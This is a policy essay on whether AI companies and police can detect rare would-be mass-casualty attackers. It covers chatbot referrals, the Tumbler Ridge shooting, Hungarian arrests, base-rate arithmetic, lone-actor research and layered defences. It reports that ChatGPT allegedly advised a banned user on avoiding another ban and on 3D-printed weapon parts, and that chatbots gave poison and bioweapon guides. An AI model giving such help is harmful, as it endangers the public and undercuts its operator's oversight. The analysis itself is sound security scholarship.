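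In June 2025, eight months before the shooting, OpenAI's automated system flagged her conversations describing gun violence, and a group of employees debated whether to tell the police, Mother Jones (2026) reports. The company's leaders decided that the case fell short of a "credible and imminent" risk. OpenAI banned the account and did not contact the police until after the shooting. It told reporters that it tries not to refer too many people, because an unannounced police visit can be distressing and raises privacy concerns, according to CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* (2026).

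Ann O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, disclosed in a letter to Canada's minister for artificial intelligence that Van Rootselaar had used ChatGPT through a second account despite the ban. OpenAI had a system for spotting banned users who return, but found this account only after the police published her name. O'Leary also wrote that OpenAI had since made its criteria more flexible and would refer the June 2025 account if the company discovered it now.

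Journalists have since published parts of the conversations. ChatGPT reportedly gave her tips on avoiding another ban (MobileSyrup, *Report details disturbing ways ChatGPT aided the Tumbler Ridge shooter*, 2026). *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons* (Joveski, 2026) describes another media report, from November, alleging that ChatGPT also advised her on assembling and using 3D-printed weapon accessories in the months before the attack. If these reports are accurate, ChatGPT kept helping her after OpenAI banned her, and the company could no longer monitor her because it had not connected her new account to her.

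Nobody can say whether a referral would have prevented the killings. Lee (2026) notes in *OpenAI updates alarm systems after murder suspect’s ChatGPT use* that the police had visited her home before, so OpenAI's information would have reached people who already had some reason for concern. They might have taken her more seriously, or they might have treated the conversations as one more mental health episode, as officers in Southport did when a boy with a knife mentioned poison.

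OpenAI's leaders may have applied their rule correctly, since in June 2025 the attack was eight months away, which is not imminent in any ordinary sense. The problem is the rule itself, and it would be worse for a biological or chemical weapon. The Southport attacker had his castor beans for two and a half years. Someone teaching himself to grow a virus could be a serious danger for a year without being an imminent one, and the police would have their best chance of stopping him during that year. A better test would be how much harm someone could do and whether he is taking steps towards it, however far off the attack may be.

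### Two arrests in Hungary

In mid-September 2026 an American AI company told the FBI that a user had been discussing attacks on individuals and groups with its chatbot. The FBI passed the information to Hungary's National Bureau of Investigation, which traced the user and arrested a 16-year-old boy at his home in Győr on 15 September. According to Origo's *Elfogtak egy győri tinédzsert az FBI információi alapján, aki terrorakcióra készült* (2026), he had discussed weapons in detail and written that there would soon be a "mass atrocity". Officers seized his phone and computer.

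The tip crossed a border quickly and led police to a person, which is more than happened in Canada. It is less clear what the arrest prevented. Police questioned the boy on suspicion of threatening a terrorist act, which carries two to eight years in prison, but the published accounts mention no weapons in the house. The Hungarian news site 444 reported that he was free while the case continued. Képernyőidő's *Egy 16 éves magyar fiú MI-vel készült fegyveres mészárlásra* (2026) points out that police did not name the company and that nobody has explained how it noticed the conversation.

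The same route led to another arrest. On 8 November the FBI warned the Hungarian police about a user who had described climbing through an acquaintance's open window, killing her with a knife and attacking her family. On 12 November officers arrested a 22-year-old foreign student in Budapest, according to 444's *Elfogták a Budapesten élő külföldi nőt, aki mesterséges intelligenciával chatelt* (2026). She told them she had been drunk, did not remember the conversation and had no intention of killing anyone. The police wanted to keep her in custody, but prosecutors released her.

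She may have been harmless, or the arrest may have prevented a real attack. Either way, a count of referrals that led to arrests would include both her and the boy from Győr. The four days between the warning and the arrest would have been too long if she had meant to act that night. A biological plot would usually leave the police more time, provided the company reported it early.

### Users who asked about pathogens and poisons

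None of the people in the Tumbler Ridge, Győr and Budapest cases is known to have wanted a chemical or biological weapon. The best evidence about users who ask for help with such weapons comes from a *Wall Street Journal* investigation in July 2026. Since the previous summer, hundreds of people had asked ChatGPT how to build biological weapons or make poisons, according to The Decoder's summary, *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*. Some received step-by-step guides that OpenAI employees thought a high-school biology student could follow. OpenAI suspended the accounts but reported none of the users to the authorities.

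OpenAI's silence is defensible, since many of the users were probably curious, testing the chatbot or writing fiction, and a question about poison does not show that anyone is about to use it. Executives had also reportedly told staff that models should not refuse too often, for fear of blocking health researchers. But if one of the hundreds of users was dangerous, OpenAI handled him badly. ChatGPT may have given him the guide before OpenAI suspended him, and the suspension left the company unable to monitor him when nobody else knew about him. He could take the guide to a competitor's chatbot and ask what to do next. Users sent similar requests to Claude, Gemini and Grok, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Other AI Chatbots Answered Pathogen and Poison Queries*.

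Anthropic has published more about its own cases. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas, including biological misuse and conventional weapons. Five case studies concern biology. According to McPhillips's *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, the users got round Claude's regional blocks and disguised the purpose of their research. Some of the work may have been gain-of-function research, which gives a pathogen new or stronger abilities. Anthropic banned the accounts and strengthened its safeguards.

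Headlines about scientists building weapons overstate this evidence. Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* describes the research as dual-use, meaning it has both peaceful and harmful applications. Engadget's *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research* explains that vaccine research can look much like weapons research. Someone who means no harm might also hide their location because Anthropic does not serve their country.

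These users were apparently researchers, unlike Martin and the teenagers in Győr and Tumbler Ridge. Referring them to the police might be useless. If a scientist works for a government weapons programme, his local police will not arrest him for it, and the company can do little except cut him off and warn other governments. Andrew Weber, a former Pentagon official responsible for biological defence, would go further and let only trusted researchers use models this capable. He mentions Russian, Chinese and North Korean weapons programmes in The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* (2026).

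Anthropic found no such misuse of its strongest models, the Fable and Mythos classes, except for one case in which someone copied a model's abilities by collecting its answers. Tighter safeguards may have deterred attackers, or the cleverest attackers may have gone undetected. Anthropic's evidence doesn't show which explanation is right, because a company can only report the misuse it finds.

### What the published figures leave out

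OpenAI claimed in its post of 30 October to have made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026. Some other counts are in OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* and in figures Anthropic (2026) published in July.

| Company and period | Published count | What it doesn't show |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July to September 2026 | Over 200 referrals to law enforcement | Type of threat, country, result |
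| OpenAI, January to June 2026 | 28 emergency requests for data from governments | How many concerned planned attacks |
| Anthropic, January to June 2026 | 11.4 million banned accounts | How many users seemed dangerous |
| Anthropic, January to June 2026 | 398,000 appeals, 42,000 of them successful | Wrong bans that nobody appealed |

Two hundred referrals in three months is a little over two a day. ChatGPT already handled more than 2.5 billion prompts a day in 2025, so even at that volume OpenAI referred roughly one user for every billion prompts. This suggests that the company still refers people sparingly, though the rate doesn't show whether it chooses the right people.

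To judge that, an outsider would need to know how many of the 200 people had a weapon or a workable plan, how many were joking, drunk or ill, and how many the police identified. OpenAI has published none of this, and it may not know, since police forces have no general duty to tell a company what they found. OpenAI linked two news stories as examples of referrals that made a difference, but a company would naturally choose its best ones. It also gave no figure for an earlier quarter, so outsiders can't tell how much its practice changed after Tumbler Ridge.

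The people OpenAI did not refer matter as much as those it did. Van Rootselaar would not appear in a count of referrals, and she became known only because she killed people. A useful report would include how many later attackers had accounts that the company had flagged, banned or never noticed. OpenAI has promised its first Community Safety Report for early 2027, covering the second half of 2026. If the report counts referrals involving chemical or biological weapons separately, that will be the first published count of them.

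Anthropic's 11.4 million bans are even harder to interpret. The total includes people who used Claude from unsupported countries or broke its commercial terms, so we can infer little from it about would-be killers. About 11% of appeals succeeded, which shows that the company makes mistakes, but the error rate across all bans may differ because most banned users did not appeal. Anthropic says it shared intelligence with the authorities "where appropriate" in the cases in its misuse report, which could mean all of them or very few.

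### Should a company refuse or keep watching?

When a chatbot refuses to answer a plotter's question, he learns that the subject attracts attention and may switch to an open-weight model, where nobody can watch him. If the chatbot keeps answering, he may reveal his name, target or progress, but the answers may help him build the weapon.

If a company answers a plotter's questions so that it can keep watching him, its chance of stopping him must be high enough to offset the help it gives. Suppose he has a chance *p* of succeeding without AI, and real answers multiply that chance by *u*. If the chatbot refuses and he leaves unnoticed, his chance stays at *p*. If the chatbot answers while the company watches, and watching gives a chance *d* of stopping him in time, his chance becomes *u* × *p* × (1 − *d*). Answering and watching is therefore safer than refusing only if *d* is greater than 1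 − 1/*u*.

At the laboratory trial's central estimate for *u*, 1.42, the company and the police would have to stop about 30% of the plotters they watched for watching to work as well as refusing. If a better model raised a plotter's chance from 1% to 5%, they would have to stop 80%, and Tumbler Ridge gives no reason to expect that they could. If an equally good open-weight model is available, a plotter can get the same answers there and loses nothing when the chatbot refuses, so any chance of catching him favours watching him. The case for refusing is stronger when a closed model is much more helpful than the open alternatives.

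A company can keep watching a user without giving them dangerous answers. It can refuse the harmful question, go on answering harmless ones and leave the account open while it tells the police. Anthropic's practice of passing some biology questions to a weaker model could work like this, because the conversation continues. Undercover officers do something similar when they pose as sellers of nerve agent without supplying any.

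A company is badly placed to run that kind of operation alone. Its staff cannot follow a suspect home, get a warrant or judge whether he has collected materials, and they would bear heavy responsibility if he attacked while they were watching. Police and intelligence officers should decide how long to wait, so the company needs to tell them early. If the police decline to act, the company can still ban him.

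OpenAI's new measures, by contrast, include ending a chat and pausing an account, both of which alert the user that he has been flagged. This may be right for an angry teenager, who might calm down or talk to a parent, and it stops ChatGPT from feeding his obsession. But a careful plotter would learn from the warning, which is a reason to refer suspected weapons cases before interrupting the user.

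### What the law requires

American law does not generally require an AI company to report a user who asks about biological weapons or poisons, but it does require online companies to report child sexual abuse material that they find. Under that requirement, OpenAI sent 126,597 reports to the national clearing house in the first half of 2026, and Anthropic sent 15,079. Neither company published a count of police referrals for threatened violence in that period.

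The US Stored Communications Act lets communications providers voluntarily give the government a user's messages without a warrant if they believe in good faith that somebody is in danger of death or serious injury. It is unsettled how far the Act covers chatbots. Like OpenAI's threshold, this emergency exception suits an imminent threat better than a project that will take a year.

The European Union's written rules go further. Its Digital Services Act requires hosting services, which store information for their users, to inform the authorities promptly if they learn of a suspected crime that threatens someone's life or safety. It is unclear how far this requirement applies to private conversations with a chatbot. Anthropic says only certain features of Claude fall within the Act.

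Canada has no clear rule either. CIPPIC, a Canadian public-interest law clinic, argues that the Tumbler Ridge shooting exposed Parliament's failure to decide what AI companies must do when their systems detect danger. OpenAI promised the government a direct point of contact for the Canadian police, but the commitment is voluntary.

Courts may create a reporting duty before legislators do. Victims' families filed seven lawsuits against OpenAI in April 2026, and survivors filed 30 more around the start of September, arguing that the company should have called the police when it closed the account, according to The New York Times (2026). *OpenAI annonce des restrictions plus strictes sur les informations liées aux armes* reports that British Columbia has also sued. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has apologised to the town for not alerting the police, according to OPB's *New lawsuits claim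 OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026). If a court finds that OpenAI had a legal duty to alert them, every AI company will have a strong financial reason to refer more users to the police.

### Privacy and free inquiry

People tell chatbots things they would not tell a friend, and some use chatbots to think through violent feelings they will never act on. If they expect the police to read those conversations, they may stop asking for help. Defenders of monitoring can reply that companies already scan conversations and that reviewers refer very few to the police, but the current 200 referrals a quarter would grow under a broad legal duty. OpenAI has other options for people in distress, including crisis lines, alerts to parents and a planned feature that lets adults name a trusted contact. These seem better than a police referral for most people whose conversations alarm a reviewer.

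A mistaken referral can do lasting damage, especially to a child. Hungarian police warned parents that the law can hold children as young as 12 responsible for some such statements. Human review reduces mistakes but cannot eliminate them when attackers are so rare (the next section covers the arithmetic of false alarms). Police can limit the harm by starting with a conversation or quietly checking their records, and reserving armed arrests for cases with evidence of a weapon.

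Scientists, journalists and novelists also need to ask about pathogens, poisons and past attacks, and a record of such questions could make an innocent person look guilty. OpenAI's new limits on details of past mass attacks apply whatever the user's reason, so a historian gets the same reduced answer as someone who admires the attacker. Verified access could protect a virologist but wouldn't help a novelist. Reviewers could help both by treating the subject of a question as weak evidence and giving more weight to signs of preparation, such as attempts to buy materials, hide a purchase or choose a target.

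Another objection is that a private company decides whom the police should hear about. The New Republic points out that OpenAI defines "imminent and credible" internally and that the public knows little about how it chose the definition or whom it consulted. It suggests letting outside groups audit such safety frameworks. Auditors could read a sample of referred and rejected cases without publishing anyone's conversations. They could also check whether reviewers are harsher on some religions, languages or political views, which counting referrals would not reveal.

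Legislators could replace the companies' discretion with a legal duty to report, but a badly written duty might make things worse. If a company faces penalties only for staying silent, it will report almost everything, as American banks do when they file millions of suspicious-activity reports a year. If it is liable for what it notices, it may monitor its users less. A narrow duty would avoid much of this. It could cover credible attempts to obtain or make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, without the requirement that an attack be imminent. It could also protect companies that report in good faith and send the reports to specialists who can tell a vaccine project from a weapons project.

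Even a well-written duty would not reach someone who runs an open-weight model at home. Monitoring therefore mainly reduces the privacy of ordinary users and catches mostly careless plotters. It is still useful, because plotters are often careless. The boy in Győr apparently described an atrocity to a company that could read his messages, and Van Rootselaar went back to the same company after it had banned her.

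## How does each defence handle determined attackers who are rare and hard to predict?

Chatbot monitoring, police surveillance and customer screening are all ways of picking out a few dangerous people from a much larger number of harmless ones. Their success depends on the accuracy of the test and on the base rate, the share of people tested who are dangerous. If the base rate is low enough, most of the people flagged by even an excellent test will be harmless.

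### The arithmetic of false alarms

Suppose a chatbot has 1.2 billion users, 100 of whom are plotting a mass-casualty attack, and the company has a test that flags 99% of plotters and 0.01% of everybody else. The test would find 99 of the 100 plotters, but it would also flag about 120,000 innocent people, so only about one in 1,200 flagged users would be a plotter. No company has shown that it has a test this good.

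If a DNA supplier ran the same test on 100,000 buyers, five of whom were plotters, it would flag about five plotters and ten innocent customers.

| Who takes the test | People | Plotters | Plotters flagged | Innocent people flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot users | 1.2 billion | 100 | 99 | About 120,000 | 0.08% |
| Buyers of a sensitive service | 100,000 | 5 | About 5 | About 10 | 33% |

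An investigator could look into the supplier's 15 flagged customers in a few weeks. At OpenAI's recent pace of about 200 referrals a quarter, referring the chatbot's 120,000 flagged users would take 150 years. For a third of the chatbot's flags to be right, the test could flag only one in every six million innocent users.

A company can improve these odds by checking in stages. If human reviewers read all the flagged conversations, kept 99% of the plotters and dismissed 99% of the innocent users, about 98 plotters and 1,200 innocent people would remain. One flag in 13 would be right, which is accurate enough for police to use. But reviewers can only do this well if they notice things the software missed, and a novelist's murder scene that the software wrongly flags may also mislead a tired reviewer.

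Detection therefore works best at points that attackers have to pass through but few innocent people do. The supplier's test, for example, cannot catch a plotter who never orders DNA.

### Predicting attackers or following leads

After the attacks of September 2001, American agencies took an interest in predictive data mining, which searches large collections of personal records for patterns that might reveal a future terrorist. Jeff Jonas and Jim Harper argued in *Effective Counterterrorism and the Limited Role of Predictive Data Mining* (2006) that this method would fail. Jonas was a data scientist at IBM, and Harper worked on privacy at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank.

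Jonas and Harper thought false alarms would overwhelm investigators. Shops use the same methods to choose whom to send advertisements, and are typically wrong more than 90% of the time. That is acceptable when a mistake costs a dollar, but not when it leads to an investigation. They also pointed out that software needs examples to learn from. Banks have many thousands of frauds a year, whereas major terrorist attacks happen once every few years and differ from one another. An agency could look for unusual behaviour instead, but terrorists could evade that by acting normally.

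Their main example is a list that Hank Asher, owner of the data company Seisint, made shortly after the September 11 attacks. He searched for people with characteristics he thought suggested links to terrorism, including religion and ethnicity. His first search produced 32,000 names. He eventually settled on the 1,200 people he considered the biggest threats, and five of them were among the 19 hijackers.

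Jonas and Harper call this a failure because more than 99% of the names were wrong. That seems slightly harsh, since five in 1,200 is far better than chance, and an agency could have compared the list with its other intelligence. But Asher drew up the list when the hijackers' identities and methods were already known, so it is no evidence that he could have found them in August 2001.

Jonas and Harper wanted investigators to start with a known suspect and trace his contacts. The CIA learned in March 2000 that Nawaf al-Hazmi, who had links to al-Qaeda, had flown to Los Angeles, but it did not tell the FBI. When the FBI began searching for his associate Khalid al-Mihdhar in August 2001, it gave the job to one agent as a routine matter. Al-Hazmi was in the San Diego telephone directory under his own name, and finding one of the September 11 hijackers could have led to others because they had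 shared flats, addresses and a credit card.

This method works well against a network, but a solitary attacker has fewer contacts to trace, and perhaps none who knows about the plot. Taipale (2007), testifying to the US Senate a month after Jonas and Harper's paper, argued that counter-terrorism does need predictive tools. He thought technical controls such as tamper-proof records of every search could help protect privacy.

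Chatbots have weakened Jonas and Harper's objection that there are too few past terrorists to learn from. Software that looks for requests to make a pathogen more dangerous can learn from examples of dangerous biology instead. A conversation about making a weapon is also much better evidence than someone's religion or shopping habits. But because attackers are rare, false alarms can still outnumber real ones, and a careful attacker can still appear normal by splitting a project into innocent-looking questions.

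### Traits that attackers share with everybody else

Paul Gill, who studies lone attackers at University College London, says that "profiling won't work". The people in his data vary in age, education, employment and marital status. Even if they had a common profile, it would probably fit far more people who never attack anyone.

Research on who pursues chemical and biological weapons has the same difficulty. According to the University of Maryland, Thomas Guarrieri, a researcher at START, found that extremists are more likely to pursue these weapons if they are older, unemployed or students. He found no evidence that education makes a difference. These patterns may help an agency that already has a list of violent extremists, but they are no use for searching the public, which includes millions of students and unemployed people.

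*The Base Rate Study* (Clemmow, Schumann and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 2,108 ordinary people to measure how common the supposed warning signs are, and compared them with 125 lone-actor terrorists. No single factor predicted terrorism. The terrorists were more likely to have had a criminal conviction, a diagnosed mental disorder or a recent crisis, but the public more often reported several other stresses, including money problems, bullying and bad relationships. Among members of the public who answered the sensitive questions directly, about a fifth had engaged with an extremist group's propaganda, and 10.9% had interacted with extremists online.

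When attackers are rare, even someone who shows a strong warning sign is very unlikely to be one. In the survey, 12.8% of people admitted to having expressed a desire to hurt others. *What do closed source data tell us about lone-actor terrorist behaviour?* by Gill, Corner and colleagues analysed police files on 49 British lone actors and found that 73.5% had expressed this desire. The two figures come from very different kinds of data, but taken at face value, they make the sign nearly six times as common among attackers. If one adult in a million is planning an attack, the chance that someone who has expressed this desire is planning one is about six in a million.

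### Most lone attackers reveal something

Leakage is a better source of leads than traits, because it is something a particular person said or did. John Horgan, a psychologist who studies terrorism, told the National Institute of Justice, the US Justice Department's research agency, that it is a myth that nobody sees lone attackers coming. He and Gill had studied 119 of them. In 64% of cases, family or friends knew the person intended to attack, and in 58% somebody knew details of the preparation.

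Other samples are similar. In the British police files, 63% of cases had an identifiable bystander, typically someone who saw worrying behaviour without knowing the plan, such as a colleague who noticed a bomb-making manual on a screen. Schuurman, Bakker and colleagues (2017), in *Lone Actor Terrorist Attack Planning and Preparation*, studied 55 lone attackers and found that most were bad at keeping secrets and generally gave away their motives and capabilities months or even years before attacking. RUSI (2016), a British defence and security think tank, gives a lower figure for Europe, where 46% showed outward signs of their extremist beliefs or an intention to act.

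These percentages probably overstate how often a future attacker will give himself away. Researchers can only study people who attacked or got caught, so anyone who kept quiet and then gave up is missing. Investigators also search a known attacker's past much more thoroughly than anybody else's. A truly solitary attacker may leak less than these samples suggest, because many "lone" attackers had ties to other people. The British sample includes pairs and people who took direction from a group, and 51% of the 49 had met members of a wider network face to face. CNA's *Affiliation Instead of Loneness* (2025), a brief from an American research organisation, says that the line between lone and group terrorism is increasingly blurred.

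Many harmless people also say alarming things. In *The Base Rate Study*, 7.8% of the public said they had witnessed a direct threat of extremist violence. The respondents came from an online panel and may not be typical, but in a country with 50 million adults, 7.8% would be nearly four million people. If they all called the police, the base-rate problem would return, because the police would have to find a few real attackers among millions of reports.

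Detection also depends on what the authorities are looking for. In a RUSI-led study of 120 European lone actors, 88% of the religiously motivated ones who were caught were found through intelligence-led work, according to Professional Security's *Lone actor terror study*. Chance played a part in 40% of the discoveries of right-wing extremists. European agencies had spent years building sources among jihadists, but they would have fewer among people whose only motive is a wish to kill.

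Leakage may also be harder to recognise when the weapon is biological, because a neighbour who would see the danger in a pile of guns may take an incubator and some flasks for home-brewing equipment.

### What threat assessors do with a warning

Professional threat assessment starts after a school, employer or relative reports someone who has given cause for concern. A team that may include police officers, psychologists and social workers gathers what different organisations know about him. The team then judges whether he is moving towards violence and decides what to do, which could mean treatment, regular visits, taking away weapons or an arrest. It reviews the case as his circumstances change.

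The method assumes that planned attacks develop over time. *Assessing the threat of lone-actor terrorism*, an evaluation of one assessment tool, describes terrorist attacks as the end of a "pathway toward violence" rather than impulsive acts, so assessors look for steps along the pathway, such as acquiring a weapon or researching a target. Most of them use structured professional judgement, in which a manual lists the factors to consider but a trained person makes the decision. Clemmow and colleagues explain that formulas that turn risk factors into a score are more useful for deciding which cases to look at first.

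The base rate of plotters is higher among people reported by somebody who knows them. Suppose people report 1,000 individuals to such a team, and five are plotters. If the team recognises 99% of plotters and wrongly suspects 1% of the others, it will identify about five plotters and ten innocent people. The team wrongly suspects innocent people at 100 times the rate of the DNA supplier's test, but the same share of its suspicions, a third, will be right because the reports have already excluded most innocent people.

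The evidence that these tools predict violence is weaker than the evidence that attackers show warning signs. Amman, Kupper and Meloy (2026), in *The Tree of Life Synagogue Attack*, applied an 18-item tool called TRAP-18 to the man who carried out the deadliest attack on Jews in American history. They found that he showed 72% of the indicators, including several that suggest a high or imminent risk. But they already knew what he had done. They would need to apply the tool in the same way to angry people who never attacked anyone to know whether it would have singled him out beforehand.

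Threat assessment also depends on someone reporting a concern and someone acting on the report. Agencies had many warnings about the Southport attacker, the kind of person threat assessment is meant for, but never combined them.

### The individuals in START's data

Besides its database of CBRN events, START keeps a database of identified individuals who used or pursued CBRN weapons. It covers 541 people between 1932 and 2024, including ordinary criminals. Binder reports that 184 of them acted alone. Of these lone actors, 136 had criminal motives, while only 11 were Islamists and 12 were right-wing extremists.

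Twelve individuals carried out plots that each killed at least five people, and together they killed 203. All 12 had criminal motives. START knew of only one who had an advanced education and judged that the others probably did not.

Counter-terrorism agencies that watch extremist groups would have had little reason to notice these 12 attackers. A relative, colleague, employer or seller of poisons would have had a better chance of noticing them. The figures also show that someone without much education can kill about 17 people, which is the average for the 12. A chatbot's refusal to discuss advanced biology would probably have made no difference.

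But a pandemic could kill far more than 17 people, and education may still matter for deadlier weapons. Binder finds that sophisticated work with biological agents is extremely rare and limited to crimes involving insiders. The data on education are also poor, since START has none for 393 of the 541 people. Of the other 148, 54 had some postgraduate education.

The most detailed comparison of lone attackers and organisations is Ackerman and Pinson's *An Army of One* (2014). They found that the CBRN plots of lone actors and small cells had been cruder, smaller and less frequent than those of formal groups. They still considered these attackers a genuine threat, at least of mass disruption. START's *CBRN terrorism by non-state actors* gives figures from the same research, which covered 458 events from 1990 to 2011. Lone actors and small cells accounted for 14% of the perpetrators, and 51% of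 their events became attacks, compared with 42% for formal organisations.

That difference might mean that lone attackers are harder to stop, or that they choose easier plots. It could also be chance, because 14% of 458 is only about 64 events.

Ackerman and Pinson's most important finding for AI is that lone actors largely matched their ambitions to their abilities, so that someone who knew he could make only a crude poison planned a crude poisoning. If this is right, a model that improves people's abilities could also lead them to attempt more harmful attacks. A year earlier, in *Gauging the Threat*, Ackerman and Pinson (2013) had suggested that lone attackers could become the biggest CBRN threat as technology made the agents easier to acquire.

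### Four types of attacker

An unskilled individual, a trained insider, a small cell and a well-funded group have different weaknesses, so each defence works better against some of them than others.

| Attacker | Intelligence and policing | Screening of buyers and materials | Restrictions on models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unskilled individual | Weak unless he leaks or has a violent past | Strong if he must order DNA, weak for common poisons | Strongest here, until an equally good open-weight model appears |
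| Trained insider | Weak from outside. Vetting and colleagues are the best chance | Weak, since he has a legitimate reason to buy | Weak in his own field, better if he needs help outside it |
| Small cell | Moderate. Members talk to each other, and one may inform | Moderate. Members can divide up their orders | Moderate. They can share accounts, but may lack a specialist |
| Well-funded group | Strongest here, if the authorities act on what they learn | Moderate. It can set up a front company, but that leaves records | Weak. It can hire experts and run its own models |

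Unskilled individuals are the most numerous and depend most on outside help, so restrictions on models hinder them most. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, point out that AI can give such a person advice tailored to their problems without requiring them to trust an accomplice. They expect this to increase both the number of attempts and their chance of success, though they think physical barriers still limit how severe the attacks can be.

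Insiders are a small and identifiable population, which makes the low base rate of attackers less of a problem. An employer can vet a few thousand people with access to dangerous pathogens far more thoroughly than a company can vet a billion chatbot users. Vetting still fails if nobody reads the records, as the case of Bruce Ivins suggests. Models may also help insiders more than they help beginners. CSIS describes an experiment from August 2026 in which researchers used AI to generate thousands of genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, made nearly 300 and recovered 16 that worked. The researchers needed expertise, specially adapted models and a well-equipped laboratory, all of which an insider might have and a beginner would not. Tiered access could make this worse, because insiders are the sort of people developers approve.

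The Counter Extremism Project's *CBRN Terrorism* notes that Aum Shinrikyo had an almost unlimited budget but could not buy a significant CBRN capability on the black market, so its own scientists spent years developing chemical weapons. If AI let a similarly well-funded group develop these weapons with fewer scientists and in less time, investigators would have fewer chances to notice it.

### When the same attacker gets past every layer

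Several imperfect safeguards can together stop most attackers, because an attacker has to get past all of them. They work less well when an attacker who gets past one is more likely to get past the next, which engineers call correlated failure. If three layers each stop 70% of attackers and their failures are independent, 2.7% of attackers get through (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3). In practice, the share is probably higher, because someone careful enough to avoid a chatbot that keeps records is probably also careful about what he orders and whom he talks to.

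Suppose 90% of attackers are careless, and each layer has a 75% chance of stopping them. The other 10% are skilled and patient and work alone, and each layer has only a 25% chance of stopping them. A layer that every attacker faces still stops 70% of them overall.

| Type of attacker | Share of all attackers | Chance that each layer stops him | Chance that he gets past all three |
|---|---|---|---|
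| Careless | 90% | 75% | 1.6% |
| Skilled, patient and solitary | 10% | 25% | 42% |
| All attackers together | 100% | 70% on average | 5.6% |

In fact, 5.6% of attackers get through, about twice what the simple multiplication suggests, and three quarters of them are skilled. Skilled attackers are also more likely to have a weapon that works. If those who get through succeed 20% of the time, and careless ones 1% of the time, the skilled tenth will carry out about 98% of the successful attacks. A government could therefore stop more than 94% of attackers and still leave most of the danger in place.

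This makes statistics about stopped plots hard to interpret. If police, suppliers and AI companies all report catching more people, they may be catching the same careless people at different points.

Attackers who are skilled, patient and solitary are rare, partly because it has been hard to become skilled alone. Learning laboratory skills usually meant spending years among teachers and colleagues, who could notice a change in behaviour, and someone who avoided other people had nobody to correct his mistakes. AI could make it easier to learn alone by teaching people in private, so the worst effect of a capable model might be to create more of the attackers that other defences are least likely to catch. This is a reason to restrict models even if police are good at catching the plotters they know about today.

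Layers of defence fail together less often when they depend on different things. Two systems that both look for suspicious conversations will miss the same careful user, however good each one is. Checks on DNA sequences, guards on uranium stocks and the removal of hazardous training data don't depend on how an attacker behaves, so patience and discretion are less useful against them. However, a skilled attacker may already have the knowledge that was removed from the training data.

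### How much weight should a small chance of disaster carry?

Kempkey and colleagues calculate expected harm by multiplying the number of attempts, the chance that each succeeds, and the severity of a success. A very unlikely attack can therefore matter more than a common one if it is severe enough. Suppose one programme prevents an attack every year that would have killed 20 people, and another reduces the annual chance of a pandemic that would kill ten million people by one in 100,000. The pandemic programme saves 100 lives a year on average, five times as many as the first, although it will almost certainly prevent nothing in any particular year.

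Nobody can measure a chance of one in 100,000, which is a serious problem for this comparison. If the true figure is one in ten million, the pandemic programme saves one life a year and the other programme is 20 times better, so an advocate of either can pick a number that gives the answer they want. But leaving out the pandemic because its probability is uncertain means treating that probability as zero, which is also a guess and probably a worse one.

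A second objection is that experts have predicted such attacks before, and the predictions failed. *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) reports that after Aum's attack, senior public figures and political scientists predicted a mass-casualty attack with CBRN weapons within five or ten years. It singles out the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison. About 25 years after Aum was active, no such attack had happened.

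The record does count against those predictions of an imminent attack. If the chance of an attack had been 10% a year, the chance of 25 years without one would have been only 7%. At 20% a year, it would have been less than 1%. But at 1% a year, it would have been 78%, and a 1% annual chance of killing ten million people is still an average of 100,000 deaths a year. The quiet decades therefore can't show that the danger is small enough to ignore. They also come mostly from a time before capable AI models.

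A third objection is that this reasoning could justify almost anything. If a tiny reduction in the chance of a pandemic is worth hundreds of lives, a government might claim the right to read every private conversation. The answer is to weigh the harms as carefully as the benefits. Reading everyone's messages would expose huge numbers of innocent people to suspicion, and an agency with too many false alarms to check might miss the real plotter. Restrictions on models need the same scrutiny, because they can delay vaccine research.

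The possibility of extreme harm changes which attackers matter most, because a measure that slightly hinders the rare person who could start an epidemic could save more lives on average than one that stops many people attempting crude poisonings. This does not by itself favour actor-focused or model-focused defences, since both can reduce the chance of a pandemic.

It also affects how to judge displacement. Binder knows of 32 CBRN plots that the plotters themselves abandoned, and in 12 of them the plotters went on to plan a conventional attack. He notes that a government might conceivably decide not to push someone away from a CBRN plot that was unlikely to work, because that person might be more dangerous with a bomb. This could make sense if police are already watching a man who is struggling to make ricin. It would be reckless if he were working with a contagious disease, because the worst-case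 harm has no comparable limit, and it becomes more reckless as AI models improve his chance of success.

A government should demand more evidence for a measure that does more harm or is harder to reverse. A filter that sometimes refuses a harmless biology question does little harm, and a company can loosen it the next day, so a small and uncertain reduction in the chance of a pandemic may be enough to justify it. Arresting someone because software flags him as a likely terrorist does far more harm if the software is wrong, and most of the people it flags will be innocent because terrorists are so rare.

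## Do the two lines of defence replace or reinforce each other?

Two defences are substitutes if having more of one makes the other less useful, and complements if it makes the other more useful. A second lock on a door is a partial substitute for the first, since it matters only against burglars who can open the first. A night watchman complements a strong lock, because a burglar who needs 20 minutes to open it is more likely to be caught by the watchman. If policing and restrictions on models are substitutes, a government with good police has less need to restrict models, but if they are complements, neglecting one wastes some of the money spent on the other.

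### A model with both defences in it

Suppose that the expected number of successful attacks a year is

N × exp(−λT) × s

Here N is the number of plots that begin each year, λ (lambda) is the monthly chance that the authorities discover a plot, T is the number of months a plotter needs to prepare, and s is the chance that an undiscovered plot works technically. The middle term, exp(−λT), is the share of plots that the authorities don't discover during preparation. The values that follow are illustrative.

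Suppose there are 20 plots a year, each with a monthly discovery rate of 0.1, 12 months of preparation and a 2% chance of technical success. About 30% of the plots, or six a year, stay undiscovered, and 2% of six is 0.120 attacks a year, or roughly one every eight years. If AI halves the preparation time and doubles the chance of technical success, the share of undiscovered plots rises to 55%, because the police are as good as before but have half as long to find each plotter. The expected number of attacks rises to 0.439 a year, more than one every two and a half years. To get back to 0.120 by policing alone, the police would have to more than triple their monthly discovery rate.

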